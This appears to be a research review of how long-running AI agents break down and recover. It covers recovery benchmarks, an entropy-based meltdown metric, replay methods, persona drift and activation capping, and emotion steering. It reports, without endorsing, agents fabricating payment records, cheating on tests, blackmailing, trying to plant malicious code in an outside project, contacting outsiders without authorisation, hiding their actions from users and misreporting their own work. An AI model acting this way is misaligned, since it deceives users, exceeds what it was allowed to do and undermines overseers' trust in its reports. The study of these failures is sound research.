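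Some studies from 2026 count recoveries from single mistakes or short loops, but not from breakdowns that last hundreds of turns. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models carry out desktop computer tasks that took over 60 steps on average. Annotators identified the decisive mistake in each of 619 failed runs. In one run, the agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges, which ended up in a saved memo and a draft post. The experimenters restored the computer to its state at the mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue for at most 100 steps. A run counted as a recovery if the agent completed the whole task correctly.

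Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, did something similar with 129 mistakes from simulated customer-service and app tasks. The model being tested had usually inherited the mistake from another model. It had to fix the mistake, finish the task and, if there was a customer, admit what had happened. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* reports how often models escaped from loops in its navigation game, and *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports how often two web agents recovered after leaving the route a person had taken.

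| Source | What the agent had to recover from | Share that recovered without help |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A mistake in a desktop task | 4.5% overall, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Dokme and colleagues | A mistake in a customer-service or app task | 2% overall, 16% for GPT-6.1-sol |
| *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* | A loop in an easy game | 62% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* | A loop in one of the hardest games | Near 0 for most models, 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
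| *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* | Leaving a person's route through a website | 36% and 31% |

These rates depend a good deal on which cases researchers include. Of the 129 mistakes in Dokme and colleagues' study, 15 were impossible to undo and another 57 had no known fix. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 20 of the 75 mistakes it faced, or 27%. Among the 37 that had a known fix, the rate was 54%. A recovery rate for breakdowns would likewise depend on whether it included cases like the radio agent's refusal to broadcast, which no fact could have corrected.

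Telling an agent that it had made a mistake helped only a little. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, doing so raised the recovery rate from 4.5% to 6.4%, and also telling the agent where the mistake was raised it to 10.0%. The failures most like a breakdown, in which the agent wrongly decided that it was finished or repeated an action until it ran out of steps, were especially hard to reverse. They made up almost a quarter of the 619 failures, but only 2 of the 86 recoveries among agents that resumed right after the mistake and were told where it was.

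The same experiment also offers some evidence on whether forgetting helps. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, and none recovered without help when they resumed 25 steps after the mistake. The mistake was still in the files, so losing the old screenshots removed only the evidence of it. However, few cases lasted that long. The published percentages imply only seven for Opus 4.8, which had recovered in 18% of cases when it resumed after 20 steps. If its chance of recovery were still 18% at 25 steps, it would fail in all seven cases about a quarter of the time.

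Agents relapsed even in these short runs. Among Dokme and colleagues' runs with a repair plan, the agent fixed the mistake at some point in 168, and later undid the fix in 18 of those.

In longer runs, explicit error messages seem to help agents recover. *ASIWorld* (2026) put agents in a persistent survival game. Most of them eventually recovered when the game reported an error, though often after extensive trial and error. They did worse when they had to remember a detail or a final step without a prompt.

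### The Meltdown Onset Point

A recovery rate for breakdowns also requires a rule for when a breakdown begins and ends. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, proposed a rule for the beginning, which they call the Meltdown Onset Point. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. At each step they looked at the agent's last five tool calls. If pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i, the entropy at step t is

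H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when all five calls use the same tool, and it rises as the agent mixes more tools. A meltdown begins at the first step where

H(t) > 1.711 bits and H(t) − H(t − 5) > 0.

The second condition requires the agent's calls to be more mixed than they were five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set both thresholds using 1,590 runs of short tasks. Five calls allow only a few possible values, so it is easy to see what the first threshold requires:

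| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| One tool four times, another once | 0.72 | No |
| Three tools, as evenly as possible | 1.52 | No |
| Four different tools | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The rule therefore flags an agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls. A confused agent may do that, but so may a competent one that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests.

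On tasks that would take a person two hours or more, the rule flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's and at most 4% of any other model's. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the highest scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns. A simpler explanation is that better agents use a wider range of tools. Khanal and colleagues have not yet compared the flags with people's judgements of which runs were meltdowns, so nobody knows how many are false alarms.

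The rule doesn't define when a meltdown ends. A fall in entropy could mean that the agent has returned to orderly work, or that it is stuck on a single tool. A study of recovery would need a separate measure of progress, such as sales in a shop or completed parts of a task.

The rule would also miss most of the well-known breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily emails to its supplier would have had low entropy, because the formula counts only which tool the agent used, not what the emails said. Khanal and colleagues write that calling one tool over and over with small variations raises an agent's entropy, but their formula gives a lower entropy in that case. An agent that refuses to use its tools makes no calls, so its entropy can't be measured.

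Their scaffold also ended such runs early. It stopped an agent that made the same call three times within six steps, and it gave at most three reminders to an agent that wrote text without using a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash received hundreds of reminders in Vending-Bench before it recovered, so these rules would have ended its run before it could recover.

Khanal and colleagues also tested a scaffold that let agents save notes and showed them those notes at every turn. On the longer tasks, the notes didn't improve any model's average score, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71 out of 1. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the steps and context space that the notes used up. They compared overall scores, so the results don't show whether notes help an agent recover from a breakdown. They also recommend resetting the context when a meltdown begins, but they haven't tested this.

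### Other uses of "meltdown" and "recovery"

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) report a much higher meltdown rate, 65%, but they define a meltdown differently, as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a page that won't load. They simulated such errors in 2,000 runs and found this behaviour in 1,297. In half of the meltdowns, the agent didn't tell the user what it had done.

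In an early trial, an agent couldn't open a text file on a researcher's website. It guessed other addresses, found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub and read every text file there. One file contained a safety test with requests for instructions on making a biological weapon, and OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using. This agent was trying too hard to finish its task, rather than giving up or getting stuck. The two meanings can overlap, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI in Vending-Bench would probably count as what Jha and colleagues call unauthorised outreach.

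Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, studied whether software features such as checkpoints, undo commands and logs help people recover from an agent's crash or mistake. Of 128 public reports of someone using such a feature in real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 no recovery, and 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in only one of 27 reports. One user tried to undo an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work.

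Hapuarachchi warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate, because 98 of the 128 cases rest only on GitHub issues, which people usually write when something breaks. For breakdowns, selective reporting can instead make recovery look more common than it is, because a surprising recovery is more likely to attract attention than an agent that stayed stuck.

### Recovery by chance

An agent may also recover with no trigger at all. Suppose a broken agent has the same small chance p of escaping each time it writes a turn. The probability that it has escaped after n turns is

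1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the median wait is about 693 turns, and 63% of agents escape within 1,000.

If every second message was a reminder, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about 418 turns between giving up and noticing the date on its email. If agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering on each turn, 34% of them would have recovered by then, so Gemini's recovery would be unremarkable.

But the chance can't be that high for every breakdown. At 1 in 1,000 per announcement, the probability that the Gemini radio station would stay stuck for some 19,000 announcements is less than one in a hundred million. (An escape here means a lasting change, not one of the station's isolated departures from its template.)

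An agent's chance of recovering may also fall as a breakdown continues, because the agent adds more broken text to its own context. This is hard to confirm by counting recoveries over time, because the agents most likely to recover tend to do so first, and the recovery rate among the rest is lower even if no agent's chance has changed. Suppose half of all broken agents have a constant 1 in 100 chance of recovering each turn, and the other half have a constant 1 in 10,000 chance. At first, about 1 in 200 agents recovers per turn. After 500 turns, nearly all the agents with the higher chance have recovered, and the rate among those still stuck is about 1 in 6,000.

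### Runs that end early

Any recovery rate also depends on how long the researchers wait. If agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering on each turn, 10% recover within 100 turns and 86% within 2,000. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report very different rates. Breakdowns that begin late in a run also have less time to end, so a simple count of recoveries makes them look more permanent than they are.

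A better estimate divides the number of recoveries by all the turns that agents spent broken, including those of agents that never recovered. Vending-Bench offers three printed runs in which the agent stopped using its tools properly:

| Agent | Turns it wrote while broken (estimated) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 418 | Recovered |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 343 | Still broken at the end |
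| o3-mini | 650 | Still broken at the end |

That makes one recovery in about 1,400 turns. With a single recovery, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 56,000. This range assumes that the three runs are typical, but Backlund and Petersson chose them because they were interesting.

The method also fails if the reason a run ends is related to the agent's condition. An agent that neglects its shop may go bankrupt before it has time to recover, and a scaffold that ends the run when an agent loops removes the agents whose recovery researchers want to observe. Similarly, if an operator steps in to help, the turns before the help should count as broken time, but the recovery that follows should not count as spontaneous.

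*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models permanent failure as well as recovery. At each step, an agent that has made an error can recover with probability r or fail for good with probability b. If no other outcome ends the error state, the share that eventually recovers is r/(r + b). With r at 1 in 1,000 and b at 2 in 1,000, only a third recover, and their median wait is about 231 steps, compared with 693 if permanent failure were impossible. The wait is shorter because most of the agents that would have recovered later have already failed.

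### Copying a run and removing one trigger

The most direct way to identify a trigger would be to copy a run just before the recovery and rerun it many times from that point. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimenters would save the model's context, its notes and the full state of the simulated shop shortly before it noticed the email's date. They would first run perhaps a hundred copies unchanged. If 90 recovered within the next 20 turns, the cause would already have been in the saved state. If only one did, the original recovery would have been luck.

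They would then remove one candidate trigger at a time. One set of copies might have the delivery email without its date, another might lack the record of the failed attempt to stock the machine, and a third might have more refusals in place of the story about a bored agent. Each candidate's effect is the share of unchanged copies that recover minus the share that recover without it. Detecting a drop from 50% to 30% would take about 95 copies in each group. Running copies from earlier points, such as 100 and 500 messages before the recovery, would show when recovery became likely.

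Removing one thing at a time can still mislead. If two emails both reveal the delivery date, deleting only one has no effect. If the agent needs both an email and its memory of the failed attempt, each will look like the whole cause. Some experiments would therefore have to remove several possible causes together. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods that change one event and rerun the rest, describes a technique for detecting such overlaps and joint effects. Experimenters should also add the suspected trigger to runs that stayed broken, since an email might help only an agent that was already about to recover.

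Researchers have already used parts of this test. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one of the ten documents a search agent had found, kept everything before that step identical and reran the agent from there. *LEAF* (2026) gave robot agents the same failed first attempt, then let them retry with or without their history. In 20% of cases with a single cause of failure, the agent succeeded only with its history, and in 1% only without it. Hu and colleagues restored 2,250 states and reran each one with different hints, but only once per hint, which is enough to estimate average rates but not how much luck mattered in any particular case.

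The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has used replays to investigate a real incident. During one of its security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again often reasoned that its targets were only part of the test, but this reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the attacks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. An agent's explanation of its own recovery, such as Claudius's story about an April Fool's joke, could be just as misleading.

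The choice of replacement text can also affect the result. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' reasoning to see whether the models would still blackmail someone. Sentences written by the experimenters had little effect, but sentences the model generated at the same point sometimes stopped the blackmail. To remove the vending agent's story, experimenters should therefore have the model generate other replies at that point and use one that is a refusal.

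Simulated shops suit this test better than real ones, because nobody can return a real office and its customers to their state on the morning of 1 April. The original model must also still be available, because a newer one might respond differently to the same saved history. In *LEAF*, when the experimenters told fresh agents the hidden cause of a failure, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 61%.

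## What the recoveries reveal about the breakdowns

Nobody has yet copied and rerun any of the well-known recoveries, so the evidence is limited to what happened around each one and what the agent did afterwards. Even this evidence counts against some explanations of the breakdowns. In the table, "present" means that something happened around the time of the recovery, whether or not it helped. "New evidence" means an email, a news item or a tool result, not advice.

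| Recovery | Old turns left the context | New evidence | Message from a person or agent | Notes rewritten | Model replaced | False belief corrected | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, vending simulation | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Yes | Unknown |
| Claudius, claim to be human | Unknown | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Partly | None reported |
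| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plea for help | Unknown | Present | Present | Unknown | Absent | Partly | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, waiting messages | Unknown | Absent | Present | Unknown | Absent | No clear false belief | Yes |
| Grok 4, pressing Enter | Unknown | Absent | Present | Unknown | Absent | No clear false belief | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, December correction | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Yes | Yes |
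| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hostile adversary | Unknown | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Yes | Yes, in a new form |
| Gemini radio station, template | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Present | No clear false belief | Partly |
| Claude radio station, "eternal" | Unknown | Present | Absent | Unknown | Absent | No clear false belief | Yes, in a new form |
| Grok radio station, "All Blues" | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | No clear false belief | Yes |

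Nobody has published a full record of what these models could read at the time, so it is unknown in every case whether old turns had left the context. Messages were present in seven of the ten recoveries, but many other messages failed to produce a recovery. Employees corrected Claudius at least three times before it changed, and the Village's automatic system had to tell DeepSeek-V3.2 six times to stop idling.

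The relapses are more informative. Problems returned at least partly in eight of the ten cases, and the other two had the least follow-up. The vending simulation had fewer than a thousand messages left when Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered, and the reports on Claudius cover only 16 more days. However, four of the ten cases involve the same agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the tendency to relapse may be partly specific to that model.

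### Four explanations and what they predict

Each of these explanations of a breakdown makes a different prediction about recovery:

- The agent has a false belief that it hasn't tested. One decisive observation should end the breakdown, and the same belief shouldn't return.
- The agent is continuing a role or a story. Any plausible way out of the story should work, whether it is true or false.
- The agent is repeating a pattern of text. New text should help even if it corrects nothing, and a true correction in the old style should do little.
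- The agent can't do the task. It may give up one explanation for its failures, but the failures will continue and trouble should return in a new form.

### An untested belief

Gemini 2.0 Flash best fits the idea of an untested belief, because it restocked once it understood the date on the delivery email. The network checks that ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an adversary look similar, but accounts differ on how long that correction lasted. If the belief returned without any new reason, the case would no longer be an example of a lasting correction.

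Claudius's recovery does not fit this explanation well. The decisive fact, that it was a digital agent, was in its instructions all along, and people repeated it. But Claudius returned to work only after a story about a prank that never happened. Gemini's correction in December 2025 also fits poorly, since it covered the agent's whole list of supposed bugs, yet the agent was blaming software again by February.

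This explanation also risks being circular. Gemini kept believing in a blockade even though it had seen its web searches succeed. If we decide afterwards that any observation that failed to end a belief wasn't decisive, nothing could disprove the explanation. It also doesn't explain why the agents didn't make easy checks sooner, such as looking in the storage room.

### A role that the model continues

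If Claudius was writing as a character, its odd recovery makes more sense. A character needs a reason to change, but the reason only has to fit the story, so an invented meeting with security could work as well as a real one.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is interacting with something like a character in a story the model is generating. A breakdown could then be a shift from the Assistant to some other character.

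Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such slides inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role they wrote five sets of instructions and asked the same 240 questions under each. They then averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over its answers in that role, and did the same for its ordinary answers as the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference

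v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the other roles).

This lay close to the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the Assistant end, while bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the opposite end.

Lu and colleagues also pushed models along the axis by adding a multiple of v to their activations. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still called itself Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. When they pushed it further, it wrote that it prayed "to the god of the code". Llama's and Gemma's responses also became mystical and theatrical under a strong push.

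The agents' breakdowns look very similar. Claudius was instructed to act as a shop owner and began to report things it had done in person. The Claude radio agent became devotional, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept declaring that "the watch is unbroken". But this is only a resemblance, because nobody has published measurements of this kind from those agents.

To see whether models drift without such a push, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Drift followed messages in which the user asked the model to reflect on its own workings, describe its experiences or write in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. Practical questions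 and small, well-defined tasks kept the model near the Assistant end.

This may help explain why some messages worked better than others. Claude Opus 4.1 asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one simple, immediate action, and Gemini stopped waiting. Flash had been writing about its own dread and its "digital prison", which is close to the material that caused drift. The reminder to continue its mission didn't give it a small task. The encouragement that made the Claude radio agent more defiant didn't include a task either.

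In one test, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then mixed in ordinary requests, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Questions about the broker's background moved the model away from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough requests for explanations, the model returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, where before it had consistently complied. Lu and colleagues describe this as an attractor, a state the model tends to return to.

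They also found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. If that were true of agents, a single ordinary request could end a bad role at once, but Qwen needed several. The latest message in a long therapy conversation also usually reflects what came before it, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the history.

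Lu and colleagues then tried to stop the drift with a method called activation capping. At chosen layers of the model, they changed the activations h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the Assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ falls below τ, the formula adds enough of v to bring it back up to τ; otherwise the second term is zero and the activations don't change. Without capping, prompts that told the models to play a harmful character got harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

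Capping would be a good test for a stuck agent because it leaves the context unchanged. If the agent then got back to work, the breakdown would have more to do with the role it was playing than with missing information. But in the published replays, the cap was active from the start of each conversation, so they show prevention and don't test recovery. The models were also fairly small, did not use reasoning, and were chatting with a simulated user instead of running a shop.

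Some cases fit the role explanation badly. Gemini 3.5 Flash offered Gemini 2.5 Pro a game as a distraction from its adversary. This was a plausible way out, but it had no visible effect. Claudius didn't take the chance to laugh the matter off when employees remarked that a language model can't wear a blazer. As with beliefs, it would be too easy to decide afterwards that every way out that failed was implausible.

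### Can a model leave a bad role?

In 2023, Nardo argued that when a language model falls into a bad role, the change is very hard to reverse, and called this the Waluigi effect, after the crooked counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A hostile character pretending to be well-behaved would also write polite answers, so polite text never rules out hostility. But one hostile line can rule out the well-behaved character for good, because only the hostile character would write it. Nardo pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had turned rude in several published conversations and had not become friendly again.

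Critics soon showed that a model won't inevitably fall into the bad character. Suppose the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with even odds between them. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character. Even if the model writes forever, the chance that it ever writes a B is one half.

A limited context changes this. If the model can read only its last ten letters, the odds for the good character never rise above 1,024 to 1. A B always has a small chance of appearing, and eventually one will. From a window full of As, that takes 2,050 letters on average.

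But a limited context also lets the model recover. While the context contains a B, the model can only write as the bad character. Ten As in a row push the last B out, which takes 2,046 letters on average if the bad character writes an A half the time. At that rate, the model spends about half its time in each role. If the bad character rarely behaves well, the model almost never recovers. With an A only one time in ten, the average wait for ten in a row is about 11 billion letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier in every email, so it had almost no chance of recovering by forgetting.

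Nardo later accepted that such falls aren't inevitable, and suggested that a model endlessly repeating one word is stuck in a similar way. The radio stations are good examples of this repetition, and most of them eventually stopped repeating a particular phrase.

The recoveries count against a broad version of Nardo's claim, in which any bad role is close to permanent. They are weaker evidence against the original version, which was about a character opposite to the one developers wanted. Claudius was still trying to serve its customers when it promised to deliver in a blazer, and Flash's bored narrator was gloomy but not hostile. The Qwen broker is better evidence against the original version, because it was a harmful character and ordinary requests brought the Assistant back. Still, that was one conversation, and the model refused the harmful request only half the time. Training has also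 changed since 2023, and developers can now include many examples of an assistant that slips and then corrects itself.

Claudius's recovery fits Nardo's reasoning quite well. One reader suggested making the hostile Bing friendly again by congratulating it on fooling its makers with a rude act. The bad behaviour would then be consistent with a good character who had only been pretending. Claudius's story of a prank similarly explained its claim to be human as the result of a trick played on a well-meaning AI.

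### A pattern of text

The radio stations are the best evidence that a breakdown can be a pattern of text. News ended the Claude agent's devotional phase, even though the news didn't refute anything. A donor's request for variety apparently got the Grok agent to move on from one jazz record. Earlier, when Andon Labs replaced the Grok model, the new model continued the catchphrases.

Text patterns explain false beliefs less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept making the same accusation even as the wording of its emails changed. Flash restocked because of what a date meant, and a different email of the same length and tone would presumably not have worked as well.

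Gemini 2.5 Pro's slogan is another case that is hard to explain if repeated wording was the main problem. Claude Opus 4.8's version reversed the slogan's meaning but kept the agent's vocabulary, which should then have made the problem worse. AI Village found the correction still in the agent's notes a week later.

### A task the agent can't do

Gemini 2.5 Pro's long record fits an agent that lacks an ability. Its explanations changed from bugs to an adversary and back, but none of the recoveries stopped its misclicking.

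Lack of ability doesn't explain the vending agent's breakdown, because the agent could stock its machine well once it tried again. Claudius fits this pattern only in part. It was a poor shopkeeper before, during and after its claim to be human, but nobody reports that its bad trading led it to repeat the claim.

Inability also does not explain why breakdowns take different forms. Grok 4 and Gemini both failed repeatedly, but Grok 4 described its problem as a "persistence loop", while Gemini published a plea for help. The difference is probably related to how each company trained its model, and recent experiments on distress support this.

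### Despair after repeated failure

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as an unsolvable number puzzle, then rejected each answer for up to seven further turns. A language model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn test, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B reached a score of 5 or above, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth.

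The Gemini models tested were less extreme than Gemma and stayed coherent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced little more than an occasional "ugh". Model family may therefore partly explain why a Gemini model wrote the message from a trapped AI. But it isn't the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the most dramatic collapses in Vending-Bench.

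Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to the later stage of training, in which a company turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had several models continue the same openings of frustrated replies. Before this training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models continued them in broadly similar ways. After it, Gemma's continuations were more distressed, while Qwen's and OLMo's were less distressed. The text explanation is therefore also incomplete, because different models continued the same words differently.

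Reassuring prompts, such as telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as a win, lowered its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations. But 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles worked much better, reducing the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those that didn't involve numbers. If Gemini resembles Gemma in this respect, the pep talk it received in July 2025 may well have helped but would have left the tendency in place.

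Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied what happens inside a model when its text sounds desperate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and used the model's activations on these stories to calculate a direction for each emotion. They then measured the model's activations along these directions while it worked.

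On a programming task with a test that no honest solution could pass, activity along the "desperate" direction rose as attempts failed and dropped when a trick passed the test. It also rose in a long coding session when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. This may be related to Sonnet 4.5's habit of finishing early when it neared what it took to be its context limit, though Sofroniew and colleagues don't make this connection. Activity along the "panicked" direction rose when a screen was stuck or broken.

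The desperation also made the model cheat more often. On seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when Sofroniew and colleagues strongly suppressed the "desperate" direction, and in about 70% when they strongly boosted it. Boosting "calm" reduced cheating.

Researchers looked for a lasting mood in a language model and didn't find one. The emotion directions mostly reflected whatever was relevant to the next few words, and the model seemed to keep track of a character's emotions by looking back at earlier text. An agent that despairs for weeks may therefore be reconstructing its despair at each turn from what it reads, rather than staying in one continuous state. That would help explain how a recovery can be so sudden.

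Earlier text can also change how a model interprets neutral information. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in words that were identical in both versions. The model's later layers represented the party as happier when the marriage was going well. An agent might similarly interpret a plain delivery notice as bad news after hundreds of complaints.

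This research explains part of the despair in agents. It shows why some models write desperate text after repeated failure, and that a representation of desperation can change a model's behavior. But in these experiments desperation mostly made the model try harder by worse means, such as cheating or blackmail, which is more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's letters to the FBI than Flash's refusal to go on.

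Nobody has yet measured how such representations change over a breakdown and a recovery. The conversations in *Gemma Needs Help* stop after eight turns, with the user still rejecting every answer. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) shows that steering emotions affects how agents perform, but leaves how emotional states develop during a task to future work.

### Several faults in one breakdown

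A breakdown can have more than one of these causes, and a recovery may remove only some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fight with its adversary seems to have had all four. It believed there was a network blockade. It wrote as a lone sentinel, possibly because of the text adventure it was playing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called its state "a kind of 'game-induced delusion'". It also repeated a slogan and kept misclicking.

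Whether Gemini recovered on 22 June depends on which part of the breakdown one looks at. The network checks removed its belief in a blockade, at least for a time. It kept its role in a friendlier version, in which the whole group now shared the watch, and it kept its slogan with a new meaning. The misclicks didn't change, and within days they led to new complaints from the agent.

The vending agent may have had two faults, a false belief about its goods and repeated refusals that kept it from looking at the evidence. If storytelling ended the refusals and the email's date corrected the belief, the agent would have needed both to recover.

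A combination of explanations can easily fit any case, so each one needs to be tested against its own prediction. For example, if Gemini still blamed bugs after its misclicks stopped, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the blame. If the Gemini radio agent had dropped its template after reading a true statement that the template was annoying, repeated text would explain less than it seems to.

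### What a recovery does not establish

A return to work doesn't show that the agent understood its mistake. After the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro called its diagnosis "a humbling experience, but a necessary one" and accepted that it had been misclicking. But it also wrote that a bug in Firefox's password manager had blocked a sign-up form, and that it had raced to get its T-shirt listed on Redbubble with a day left. AI Digest's staff corrected both claims. The password manager hadn't caused the problem, and Gemini had uploaded the shirt to Printful with five days to spare. As far as they knew, its Redbubble shop never worked. An account like this is poor evidence of insight, though an agent may misremember events that it understood at the time.

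Recovery also doesn't show that the agent felt bad before or feels better now. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly make no claim about subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares their findings with how emotions work in living things, and asks what else a model would need for its emotion-like states to serve the same purposes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model trained on human writing could inherit the relations between fear, anger and shame without having emotions of its own. Steering doesn't settle whether a model feels anything, because the concept of desperation can affect its output simply by helping it predict text. Better evidence would be an internal state that changed with the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts couldn't fully explain.

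Finally, a recovered agent may not be safe to leave running. Calm text is weak evidence of safety, since Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated when its "desperate" direction was boosted, without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. Soligo and colleagues warn that training more capable models not to express distress may leave its causes in place. After Qwen had returned to its normal range, it still went along with a harmful request in half of the runs. Only two days after retracting its theory about the adversary, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent nearly a whole working day posting the same call for help.
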